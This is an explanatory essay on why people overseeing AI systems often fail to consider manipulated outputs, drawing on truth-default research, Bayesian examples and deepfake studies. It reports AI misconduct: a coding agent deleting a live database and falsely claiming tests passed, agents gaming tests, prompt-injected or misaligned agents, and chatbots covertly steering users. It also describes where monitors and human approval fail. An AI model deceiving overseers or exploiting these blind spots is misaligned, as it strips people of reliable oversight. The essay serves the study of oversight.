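# Overseers who do not consider that an AI output may have been manipulated

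## The two steps in catching a manipulated output

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what AI systems produce or do, and step in when something is wrong. Some of what they check may be manipulated, meaning that someone, or the AI system itself, has made or altered it so that the person checking will believe something false about it or choose what someone else wants. The person can miss the manipulation because the possibility never occurs to them, or because they consider it and judge wrongly. In both cases, an observer sees only that the person approved the output.

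Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on such clicks. Anthropic develops the AI model Claude and sells Claude Code, a programming agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by running commands on a computer. Under manual review, the agent asks the user to approve or refuse a command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 910 approved it.

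Nobody had disguised the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was detectable. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Their attention probably lapsed, since it is hard to believe they forgot during the session what a destructive command looks like. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because the testers had none of their own code at stake and Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with its automated check. But ordinary use looks similar. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, most of them presumably harmless, while they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

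However, the experiment recorded only the click. Some of the 910 may have read the command, wondered about it and let it through anyway.

### Who oversees AI systems, and why

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening to reduce risk. People at several levels of an organisation can do this. A radiologist corrects one AI-written report, a developer watches for declining performance over thousands of them, and a compliance officer may order retraining. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. AI systems now do some of the checking too, as in Anthropic's automated check. An overseer is therefore any person or AI system whose judgement of a model's output is used to approve, correct or train the model.

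Much of this judging happens before a model is released. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers. A second model learns from these judgements to predict how highly people will rate an answer, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems whose behaviour results from RLHF or its variants.

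The weak point is that people can reward only what they believe they have seen. Lang and Forré recount an early case in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand whose task was to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was merely in front of the ball, the evaluators took this for a grasp, and the wrong behaviour earned positive feedback. Lang and Forré put the point in a formula. Call the properties of behaviour that an evaluator cares about "features". The evaluator's rating is then a sum over features:

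rating = Σ (strength the evaluator believes the feature has) × (value of the feature)

The true worth of the behaviour is calculated the same way, but with actual strengths instead of believed ones. If "ball grasped" has a value of 1 and nothing else counts, a hand that is only in front of the ball has a true worth of 0. An overseer who believes the hand has grasped the ball still gives it a rating of 1, and training uses that rating.

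Developers and outside evaluators also act as overseers when they test models before release and use the outputs to judge what the models can do and how they behave. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A reassuring result may therefore be weak evidence of how the model will act outside the test.

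Once a model is in use, the overseer is often whoever is working with it. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched their agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had, and how tired they were. Even close watching may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an agent's action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it, since a harmless-looking command can complete a harmful sequence.

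Catching a manipulated output becomes harder as AI systems improve. "Scalable oversight" refers both to this problem and to the methods meant to solve it by letting weaker judges supervise more capable systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions of the problem. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described it as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI. Overseers in that situation are short of time and may never consider whether an output was manipulated. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, in which case an overseer may consider manipulation but lack the ability to judge the output correctly.

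Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The proposed methods mostly address overseers' lack of ability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes several. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Iterated amplification splits a hard question into easier ones and uses their combined answers for training. In weak-to-strong supervision, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production. In practice, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

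### AI-made, mistaken or manipulated

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent had also falsely reported that tests of the code had passed. Lemkin discovered the false report through a later failure. "I caught it when our batch processing failed", he wrote in a post that California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reproduces.

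Lemkin knew all along that an AI system had written the report, but that did not settle whether the report was a blunder or a deception. Lemkin called it lying and, according to TechTarget, complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. A judge can suspect that an output is AI-made, which concerns its origin, or that it is mistaken, which concerns its accuracy. Suspecting manipulation means suspecting that the output was shaped to mislead or steer the judge. A manipulated output can be free of lies, as when a chatbot truthfully praises a sponsored book and keeps quiet about better ones. Most errors are not manipulation, because they serve nobody.

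Gaube and colleagues likewise list detecting inaccurate outputs and spotting malicious manipulation as separate parts of an overseer's job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve while trying to help. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page to make the agent serve the attacker's ends, which is known as prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Overeagerness and honest mistakes produce errors. One would expect manipulated outputs to come from prompt injection and misalignment, although an action with either cause may not be disguised.

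When Anthropic drew up this list, it wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice, but that statement is now out of date. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) points to recent incidents in which AI systems pursued goals their supervisors would not have approved, such as hacking other companies. The systems left many traces in their logs and written reasoning, and Rein considers current systems still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. But he argues that anyone who treats an AI system as a possible adversary should also treat its transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input.

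Checking an output for mistakes is not enough to detect manipulation. Someone looking for mistakes can use the agent's account of its work as a guide to where things might have gone wrong, but someone looking for manipulation has to consider that the account itself may be deceptive. One participant in *Are You Sure?*, a study of compromised agents by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), trusted the AI with the logic and said, "I just check for simple syntax errors". Checking only for syntax errors would catch very few deceptions.

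Researchers have often studied whether people can tell AI-made content from human work, but this bears only indirectly on manipulation, because a person can know that an AI produced something and still miss its purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot instructed to push sponsored titles. They knew they were talking to a chatbot, but fewer than one in four reported noticing any steering. A reader who correctly spots that a colleague used AI to draft an honest letter has also not caught any manipulation.

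The gap is wide for text but narrower for deepfakes, which are synthetic video or audio that passes for a recording of a real person. A viewer who realises that such a video is synthetic has usually also seen through the deception. Experiments on AI-written text can still show whether readers think of a question without being prompted. They are a poorer guide to whether those readers would correctly answer a question about manipulation, because the signs that a machine wrote a text differ from the signs that the text is manipulative.

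### Noticing and identifying

Salvi and colleagues split their measure of detection into two parts, and the same split works for any manipulated output. The noticing rate is the share of judges who raise the possibility of manipulation at all. The identification rate is the share of those judges who then correctly say what was manipulated. Multiplied together, they give the share of judges who catch the manipulation:

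catch rate = noticing rate × identification rate

In an invented example, 10 of 100 judges suspect manipulation and 8 of those 10 find it, so the catch rate is 10% × 80% = 8%. In a second group of 100, 80 suspect it but only 8 find it, so the rate is 80% × 10%, which is also 8%. Anyone who saw only the final figure would think the groups were alike. Perfect detection tools would raise the first group's rate only to 10%, because 90 of its judges would never use them. A reminder that led half of that group to consider manipulation could raise the rate to 40%. The same reminder would barely help the second group, whose rate would reach only 10% even if every judge suspected manipulation. Those judges need better tools or more skill.

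The 40% figure is probably too high. It assumes that people who become suspicious only after a reminder are as good at finding the manipulation as people who became suspicious unaided. They may well be worse, since the unaided group probably includes the best judges and the people who saw the clearest clues.

How to interpret an experiment depends on whether its judges were given such a reminder. An alerted judge (many papers say "primed") has been told, or directly asked, about possible manipulation. An unalerted judge has not, and may be in what psychologists call the truth-default, accepting a message without asking whether it is honest. When an experimenter shows people a video and asks whether it is fake, the question makes every participant consider the possibility, so the noticing rate is 100% by design. If 80% of these judges answer correctly, that is evidence about the second step,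 but it does not mean that 80% of viewers would catch the fake at home. If only one viewer in ten would think to ask, the figure at home is closer to 8%.

Experiments with alerted judges usually report a hit rate, the share of manipulated items that the judge calls manipulated. This means little without the false alarm rate, the share of genuine items that the judge calls manipulated, because a judge who calls everything manipulated has a perfect hit rate. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, which targets dangerous actions in general, shows how the two rates can rise and fall together. It begins with a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. In Anthropic's tests, this filter flagged about 93% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%, but the hit rate also fell,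 to 83%. A warning to human judges can likewise raise both rates, so a higher hit rate may mean that judges need less evidence before objecting (a lower criterion) and are no better at telling manipulated items from genuine ones (their sensitivity).

How much of the failure lies in the first step depends on how one counts. When the chatbot of Salvi and colleagues openly pushed the sponsored books, 22.3% of participants reported some bias, and the products they named were truly sponsored 80.1% of the time, which gives a catch rate of 17.9%. Li and colleagues had people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, after only a general disclaimer at the start. In that group, 8.6% noticed anything odd and 2.7% correctly described the attack, which implies an identification rate of about 31%. Failures to notice made up roughly 95% of all failures in the first study and 94% in the second.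 If everyone had been suspicious and identification rates had stayed the same, the book buyers would have caught the steering about 80% of the time, but more than two-thirds of the people working with compromised agents would still have missed the attack.

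## Why the possibility does not come to mind

Most people in those two studies noticed nothing. One possible explanation comes from research on lying between people, and the communication scholar Timothy Levine calls it truth-default theory.

### Passive belief and what ends it

People believe others unless something makes them suspicious, and the thought that perhaps they should not "does not even come to mind", as Levine writes in *Truth Default Theory*. This kind of belief is passive. Someone who hears from a colleague that a meeting has moved to three o'clock turns up at three without first assessing whether the colleague is honest.

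Truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are, is different from the truth-default. It also appears in people who have thought hard about whether a message is a lie. A person in the truth-default has either never considered the question, or has considered it, found too little evidence and gone back to believing. Truth-default theory covers any attempt to mislead, including omissions and true statements arranged to suggest a false conclusion, so it applies to most manipulated outputs as well as to plain lies.

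Listeners assume by default that a message is honest until something makes them suspicious. *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) lists the triggers that Levine has proposed: an apparent motive to deceive, a manner that seems dishonest, an incoherent message, a message that conflicts with known facts, and a warning from a third party. Only a strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious. The listener then looks for evidence, which may or may not be enough to conclude that the message is deceptive.

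An overseer of an AI system may meet few of these triggers. Text has no demeanor that could seem dishonest, a capable model writes coherently, and many users probably do not think of a chatbot as having motives. The remaining triggers are warnings and conflicts with known facts, and an overseer notices such a conflict only by knowing the facts or looking them up.

People may not suspect a lie even when they know of a motive for it. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants judged statements about sexual harassment. (CBCA, or criteria-based content analysis, is a method of rating the quality of a statement.) Most participants who received no background information judged all three statements true. Information suggesting a motive to lie made participants more doubtful, but not when the statement was of high quality. If this carries over to AI systems,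 knowing of a motive may not make overseers more doubtful, because language models easily produce detailed and coherent accounts.

Levine (2026) applies his theory to AI in *Automated Trust*. He starts with students who use references that an AI system has made up, and argues that people do not consider whether information is true unless something prompts them to. The extension is plausible, but he based the theory on conversations between people, and users may have different expectations of a machine.

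### What people write down when nobody mentions honesty

It is hard to test whether a question occurs to people, because asking them about it brings it to mind. Researchers avoid this problem with thought-listing. They show people a message, ask them to write down whatever they were thinking, and count how often they mention honesty.

Clare and Levine tested how often people think about honesty with and without a prompt. In their first experiment, 72 people watched taped interviews in which speakers talked about their own lives. Each interview contained 16 messages, each made up of one question and its answer. Some participants listed their thoughts before answering the standard question about whether the speaker was lying, and the others answered that question first. Clare reports that participants who listed their thoughts first mentioned honesty for 4.23% of messages, compared with 23.93%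 for those who answered the question first. In a second experiment, 68 people interviewed someone face to face and gave their thoughts aloud. They mentioned honesty for less than 1% of messages without the prompt and 8.46% with it.

These are shares of messages, and the share of people who mentioned honesty could be much higher. At 4.23% of 16 messages, the average participant mentioned it about 0.7 times. If nobody did so twice, about two-thirds of the participants mentioned it once. The same calculation for the face-to-face interviews gives at most about one person in six. The rate per message matters more for an overseer who approves one output at a time, since doubting one output does not help with the manipulated one ten outputs later.

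Coders counted any explicit remark about honesty, whether trusting ("she seems truthful") or suspicious ("he is making this up"). People therefore reported suspicion less often than the percentages suggest.

Clare's third experiment tested whether people think about honesty more when a message matters to them. In it, 186 students watched a ten-minute video of a job interview. Some heard that the applicant wanted a seat on a board with a say over tuition fees and graduation requirements, while the others heard that she wanted a minor research job. Clare also told a third of the students that the applicant might be somewhat deceptive and asked them to try to work out whether she was lying.

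The stakes made almost no difference to how often students thought about honesty. Students listed about seven relevant thoughts each, and on average 0.81 of these concerned honesty when the job was important and 0.72 when it was not. This is a weak test, because even the students in the high-stakes group rated the appointment as only moderately relevant to their lives. Still, it gives no reason to expect that overseers will think of manipulation unprompted when a decision is important.

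The instruction to look for lies worked better, but less well than expected. Among students who listed their thoughts before seeing any questions about honesty, it raised the average number of thoughts about honesty from 0.42 to 0.79. Across the whole experiment, 59.1% of students mentioned the applicant's honesty at least once, about as many as mentioned her low-cut top (59.7%). So a general warning does not guarantee that people keep the possibility in mind.

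Thought-listing probably misses some doubts, because people write down what is salient and easy to put into words. Clare also gave the students a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether the applicant's honesty had crossed their minds. Students who had not been told to look for lies averaged 5.26 on its seven-point scale, which suggests they thought about honesty a lot, but they hardly mentioned it in their written thoughts. The questionnaire probably overstates how much they thought about honesty, because its questions bring honesty to mind. An experiment that measures noticing with a direct question at the end may overstate it for the same reason.

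Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) suggest that people can register a lie without being aware of it, and that this knowledge becomes conscious when being deceived would harm them more than showing distrust. If they are right, some of Clare's participants who stayed silent had detected lies without knowing it. This would change little for oversight, because an overseer cannot act on a suspicion that never becomes conscious.

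The subtitle of Clare and Levine's later paper, *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019), refers to the "low frequency" of unprompted judgements. A 2020 study by Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore used online videos instead of interviews. Each participant watched one of six clips, including educational lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an absurd satire of one, and then listed their thoughts. The researchers used automated searches, rather than human coders, to find words related to deception. They found little sign of disbelief except among viewers of the satire, and even extreme implausibility did not make every viewer doubtful.

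Political speeches prompted surprisingly little doubt, given how often people say that politicians lie. However, a word search would catch "liar" but could easily miss "give me a break". It is solid evidence that few viewers wrote about deception, but weaker evidence that few thought about it. Researchers have since questioned readers of AI-written messages in the same way, without mentioning the answer they were looking for.

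### Where the 54% figure comes from

Reports on lie detection often state that people are right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges, who had no training or special aids, correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which averages to 54% when half the messages are lies.

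All of this describes alerted judges. As Levine points out in *When to believe lies*, the researchers told them that some messages might be lies and asked them to sort the lies from the truths. According to Clare, researchers had spent decades asking why people judge messages to be deceptive, but not when they make such judgements at all. The 54% is therefore evidence only about the second step.

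Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that without a prompt to consider deception, people's accuracy on lies is "near zero, not 54%". He gives the example of psychology laboratories, where a research assistant often pretends to be another participant and the real participants almost never suspect it. This is an observation from experience, not a measured rate, but many experiments depend on it being true.

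The 54% and "near zero" figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an average over lies and truths and the second covers only lies. On lies alone, alerted judges score 47%. When half the messages are lies, someone who believes everything scores 50% overall by getting every truth right and every lie wrong. Overall accuracy therefore barely distinguishes a person who never considers deception from one who is looking for it.

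The even split is also unrealistic. Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park use a simple formula to calculate what happens with other mixtures:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

If 90% of messages are honest, a person who believes everything is right 90% of the time. A judge who has been alerted to possible lies and has Bond and DePaulo's average scores (61% of truths and 47% of lies identified correctly) is right only about 60% of the time. Believing everything is more accurate than this judge whenever more than about 55% of messages are honest. If only 10 messages in 1,000 are lies, the judge catches about 5 of them and wrongly accuses nearly 390 honest speakers.

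Levine regards the default of believing people as useful rather than a flaw, because most people are honest most of the time, so believing them usually leads to true beliefs. Verifying every statement would also slow everything down. But this calculation gives equal weight to believing a lie and doubting a truth, and it assumes that judges have nothing better to rely on than how a speaker comes across. Levine expects much higher accuracy when people can check facts, use what they already know and consider motives. Overseers can often do these things, so they lose more if they never think to.

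### Default or educated guess?

In *ALIED* (short for "adaptive lie detector"), Street (2015) argues that people make informed guesses about whether a statement is true, rather than believing it by default. They use clues about the particular statement, such as a confession that it is false, and general knowledge, such as the experience that salespeople often lie. When the clues are weak, they rely on what they know about the setting. Because people are honest in most settings and most clues to lying are poor, people usually guess "true", which researchers observe as a truth bias.

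In support, Street cites an experiment in which some judges could answer "unsure" instead of choosing between lie and truth. These judges showed a smaller truth bias, as one would expect if part of the bias came from guessing. Street also cites studies in which police officers, who expect people to lie to them, lean towards calling statements lies. A fixed default should not reverse like this. Levine, however, reports that he has never seen a lie bias in his own data.

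Street's main complaint about truth-default theory is that it is hard to test. The list of triggers is open-ended, so a supporter can label whatever made someone suspicious a trigger after the fact. This criticism is fair, but it also applies in part to Street's own account. He admits that his account does not specify how people choose among the many things they know about a setting.

Most of the evidence for Street's view comes from people whom researchers had asked to judge honesty, and an "unsure" button also reminds them that the statement might be false. These experiments show that alerted judges guess from context. Levine could accept this and still claim that unalerted people do not consider the question. But thought-listing cannot rule out a quick guess that leaves no conscious trace. Levine's account may be roughly right about why people do not raise the question, and Street's about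 how they answer it when they do.

Some experiments could better distinguish Levine's view from Street's. Levine holds that suspicion takes mental effort and belief does not. Street expects whichever judgement fits the setting to be easier, so believing should take more effort in a setting full of lies. Researchers could distract people with a second task in such a setting. More belief among the distracted people would support Levine, while no change or more disbelief would support Street. Street cites an experiment of this kind in which distraction did not significantly change how often suspicious people called statements lies. But the researchers had made these people suspicious beforehand, so on Levine's view they had already stopped believing by default.

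Another test would be to vary the share of lies. Where people expect lies, Street predicts that they become more accurate as lies become more common, while a fixed tendency to believe would make them less accurate. For the test to be fair to both sides, people would have to learn from experience, without any warning, that the setting is dishonest. Levine would also have to say beforehand whether such experience counts as a trigger, because otherwise the theory could fit either result.

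If overseers guess sensibly from context whether an output has been manipulated, telling them how often this happens should improve their judgement. But if the question does not occur to them, they may know the rate and still not think of it when approving an output.

### What a missing hypothesis does to reasoning

Probability theory makes this difference precise. Bayes' rule describes how a rational judge should revise a belief. The judge starts with a prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence at hand, and ends with a posterior, the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

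posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio says how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a judge thinks that 1% of outputs are manipulated, which is odds of 1 to 99, and then sees something 20 times likelier in a manipulated output. The odds become 20 to 99, and the posterior is 20/119, or about 17%. Other priors lead to very different conclusions from the same evidence:

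| Prior | After one such clue | After two independent clues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% |

A judge with a small prior can still be convinced that an output was manipulated, though slowly. At 17%, the judge still thinks, correctly, that the output is probably genuine, but that chance of manipulation is usually high enough to justify looking further. If the prior is zero, no evidence can change the judge's mind, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

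People more often fail to think of manipulation than rule it out, and few would say it is impossible. Until they think of it, however, they reason as if it were impossible and assign its probability to the explanations they have considered. With AI systems, an ordinary mistake is an obvious alternative explanation, since almost every user knows that these systems make them.

In an invented example, a coding agent produces 10,000 test reports, of which 8,900 are accurate, 1,000 contain an honest mistake and 100 are manipulated. An overseer spots a discrepancy between a report and the log of what the agent did. Such discrepancies occur in 1% of accurate reports (89), 20% of reports with an honest mistake (200) and 60% of manipulated reports (60). Of these 349 reports, about 17% are manipulated and 57% contain an honest mistake. An overseer who considers only accuracy and honest error leaves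 out the 60 manipulated reports and puts the chance of an honest mistake at 69%.

So far the two overseers do not differ much, and both would guess that the agent had made a mistake. They move apart when more discrepancies of the same kind turn up in the same report:

| Discrepancies found | Manipulation, if the overseer considers it | Honest mistake, if the overseer does not consider manipulation |
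|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 69% |
| 2 | 47% | 98% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.9% |

The figures hold only if each discrepancy is separate evidence, which is often untrue because a single bug can cause several. But the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact numbers. Evidence that should make this overseer suspect manipulation instead makes them almost certain that the agent is merely careless.

Mistakes and manipulation call for different responses. An overseer who finds a mistake corrects it and perhaps makes a note to watch for similar ones. An honest mistake in one test result is only limited evidence about the others. But if someone has manipulated the report, the parts that look fine are suspect too, because whoever shaped the report also chose what the overseer would see. Correcting the visible flaw then makes matters worse, since it removes the one clue that something was wrong and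 the reviewer approves what remains.

A later reminder can prompt an overseer to consider manipulation, but the overseer may still underestimate its probability. An overseer who has found three discrepancies would have to reassess them as possible evidence of manipulation. If the overseer has already fixed and forgotten them, the reminder brings the overseer's estimate only to the starting prior of 1%, when the evidence supports 73%.

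### Evidence that never arrives

In ordinary life, experience often corrects a wrong prior about whether someone is honest, because people discover many lies afterwards, when the facts come out or the liar confesses. But an overseer who sees no reason to check an AI's output may never learn that it was manipulated, and so may keep the wrong prior.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's outputs are manipulated, and that 2% of the manipulated ones eventually come to light without anyone checking. Over 200 outputs, 10 are manipulated, and there is about an 82% chance that the overseer hears of none of them. Two hundred outputs without trouble are almost no evidence against manipulation, because the record would probably look the same with 10 manipulated outputs as with none, but they feel like a good record to the overseer.

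Now suppose the overseer carefully checks 20 of the 200 outputs, chosen at random, and that a check detects manipulation in four out of five manipulated outputs. The chance of finding at least one case rises to about 56%, and with 60 checks it is about 91%. Random choice matters because an overseer who checks only the outputs that look odd learns about clumsy manipulation but not about manipulation that looks normal. Rarity also makes manipulation harder to find, even for people who look for it, just as people doing visual searches miss rare targets more often than common ones.

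### When not checking is reasonable

None of this means that an overseer should check everything. Trust works well where honesty is the rule and being deceived does little harm, as Levine argues, and suspicion helps where deception is common or especially damaging. As a rule of thumb, a check is worth making when

probability of manipulation × chance that the check finds it × damage prevented > cost of the check

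Checking for manipulation takes time, including time spent on false alarms. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is manipulated, and a 5-minute check catches half of manipulated outputs. If a missed case takes 40 hours to repair, the check saves an average of 1.2 minutes of repair work, which is less time than it takes. If a missed case takes 400 hours to repair, the check saves an average of 12 minutes and is worth making. A person who skips the check on a draft email but makes it on a command that could delete a database may be acting sensibly.

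But an overseer can apply this rule only after thinking of manipulation. Two people may approve the same output without checking, one because the risk is small and the other because they never thought of it. They do equally well as long as conditions stay the same. When the agent gains access to more valuable files, or begins to read web pages that an attacker can edit, only the first person has a reason to reconsider.

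The base rates that justify trusting people may also not apply to AI systems. Among people, a few prolific liars tell most lies, so wrongly trusting one stranger usually does limited harm. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a model that has learned to mislead users in some situation may mislead all of them at once. An update can also suddenly change how often a model misleads users, so a record of honest outputs from last month's version is weaker evidence than the same record from a colleague.

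An overseer can reasonably skip most checks if someone else reviews a random sample of outputs and reports the results. Without such sampling, each overseer may trust the model because no colleague has reported a problem, even though none of them has looked for one.

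## Deepfakes watched with and without a warning

Researchers can test both steps with the same deepfake by showing it to some people without comment and to others with a warning. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) did this with a deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise.

### One fake among five clips

Lewis and colleagues randomly assigned 1,093 people in the UK to three groups and excluded 13 who had already seen the deepfake used in the study. Everyone watched a one-minute interview with Tom Cruise, to get used to how he looks and talks, and then five more clips of him. For one group (361 people), all five clips were genuine. For the other two (354 and 365 people), the fourth clip was a deepfake by the visual effects artist Chris Ume. The researchers warned only the group of 365, explaining what deepfakes are and saying that at least one of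 the five clips was one.

After watching, the two unwarned groups answered a vaguer question about whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of the people who had seen only genuine clips, 34.1% said yes, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake. The deepfake made no measurable difference, but with groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a true increase of five or six percentage points.

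The question makes it easy to answer yes even when nothing is fake, as a third of viewers did. It does not mention fakery, so a strange joke or an abrupt cut is enough for a yes. Its wording also implies that there was something to find, and it covers five clips at once. If each clip seems odd to 8% of viewers, independently of the others, 34% will find at least one clip odd.

The 32.9% includes people who were puzzled by a genuine clip, so it doesn't measure how many noticed the deepfake. In both groups, people most often named the second clip, which was genuine. Comparing the groups removes these false alarms, but it can also hide some real suspicion, because someone who found both the second clip and the deepfake odd would have said yes even without the deepfake. The deepfake was the second most frequently named clip in its group, so a few viewers probably noticed something about it.

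In the alerted group, 21.6% picked only the deepfake. The warning had already made the whole group consider that a video might be fake, so the rest failed at identifying which one was. About 45% picked more than one video and so wrongly flagged at least one genuine one. Of those who picked a single video, 39.3% chose the right one, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

The 21.6% is a strict score because it requires the right verdict on all five clips. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time gets all five right only about 12% of the time. The share of viewers who flagged the deepfake at all must be higher, since many who picked several clips probably included it, and could be as high as 67%. But a viewer who flags the deepfake along with two genuine clips still does not know which one is fake.

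Most viewers who were not warned did not notice the fake, and most of those who were warned could not single it out. If the unwarned viewers had received the same warning, only about a fifth of them would have judged all five clips correctly.

Knowing about deepfakes in general did not clearly help participants detect them. About 36% had heard of deepfakes before the experiment, and in the unalerted groups these people were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they also did so when every clip was genuine. In the alerted group, neither knowing about deepfakes nor feeling confident was associated with better detection.

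### What comes to mind

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found more suspicion among viewers who had not been warned. The researchers ran five experiments with 2,215 participants, mostly using short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Half of the speeches were real. For the other half, the researchers wrote a script, had a voice actor or a text-to-speech program deliver it, and used an algorithm to match the politician's lip movements to the words.

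Participants in the first four experiments answered direct questions about authenticity. In Experiment 1, 501 people judged 32 speeches. They knew that half were fabricated and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Each speech appeared in one of seven formats, and accuracy rose from 57% for transcripts alone to 86% for video with sound. Another 41,313 people did the same task on a public website, and their accuracy followed a similar pattern.

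Experiment 2 removed the feedback, and its 302 participants were not told how many videos were fake. They caught 83% of the presidential deepfakes with an actor's voice, but only 72% of those with a text-to-speech voice. They called 14% of the real presidential videos fake.

In Experiment 3, fabricated speeches made up 20% of what some of the 1,006 participants saw and 80% of what others saw, and nobody told them which. People who saw mostly fakes were less inclined to call a speech fake. Their hit rate was 5.8 percentage points lower than the other group's, and their false alarm rate was 7.2 points lower. Groh and colleagues suggest that people do not expect fakes to be so common. The result does not help decide between Levine and Street, because these participants were already alerted.

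Experiment 4 used only real footage, with either the politician's own voice or an actor's. The footage made the actor's voice more believable. The 206 participants recognised the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only about 75% of the time when they also saw the footage.

Only Experiment 5 bears on whether people notice a fabrication without being warned. Groh and colleagues moved it off their usual website, Detect Fakes, and told 200 new participants only that they would see the kind of material found on social media. After each of ten items, participants wrote down what came to mind. Three of the researchers read the answers and counted one as suspicious if at least two of them thought it suggested that the item was fabricated.

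| Format | Suspicion voiced about fabricated items | Suspicion voiced about real items |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% |

All of the fabricated items came from the text-to-speech set. When asked directly about videos from this set, people in Experiment 2 caught 72% of the fakes. In Experiment 5, people voiced suspicion about 32.4%. Groh and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, which makes the comparison less reliable. People who were asked directly also raised more false alarms (14% against 6%), so some of the extra hits probably came from people being readier to say "fake". Even so, a gap of 40 percentage points is hard to explain unless many viewers who could have spotted the fake did not think to look.

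As with lies, overall accuracy would have hidden most of this gap. If silence counts as a judgement that the item is real, the unalerted participants were right about 51% of the time for transcripts, 52% for audio and 63% for video. The alerted participants in Experiment 3, who judged the same speeches, scored 58%, 65% and 74%, which is only 7 to 13 points higher.

Participants were evidently willing to mention a fake when they noticed one. Everyone also saw an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses change shape, and 86.5% of the answers about it voiced suspicion. Half of the participants saw it before the speeches, which seems to have made them somewhat more suspicious afterwards. Participants may still have left weaker doubts unwritten, as probably happened in Clare's thought-listing.

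The exact percentages also depend on who reads the answers. One of the three researchers found suspicion in 22% of them, and the other two found it in 11%. They disagreed most about transcripts, where doubt that a politician said something is hard to distinguish from doubt that it is true. The answer "I'm not sure if Biden actually said this or not" counted as suspicion, although one of the three had not marked it.

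People would probably notice fewer fakes of this quality in ordinary life than participants did in Experiment 5. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters about it, which people scrolling through a feed don't have to do. Half of the speeches were also fabricated, probably a larger share than in a feed.

Quality is one likely reason that so many more people noticed these fakes than noticed the one of Tom Cruise. Groh and colleagues single out the Cruise deepfakes as unusually realistic, since their makers combine AI with conventional video editing and a trained look-alike. Content is another likely reason, because a president who says something out of character gives viewers a reason to wonder whether the video is real, while the Cruise clip was neutral. The questions also differed. Groh and colleagues asked for a comment after every item,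 while Lewis and colleagues asked only once, after all five.

The differences between formats fit Levine's idea that people need a trigger to become suspicious. A badly matched mouth or a flat voice can be a trigger, but a transcript has neither. When people had only a transcript, they voiced suspicion almost as rarely about invented speeches as about real ones.

### When the question comes after the video

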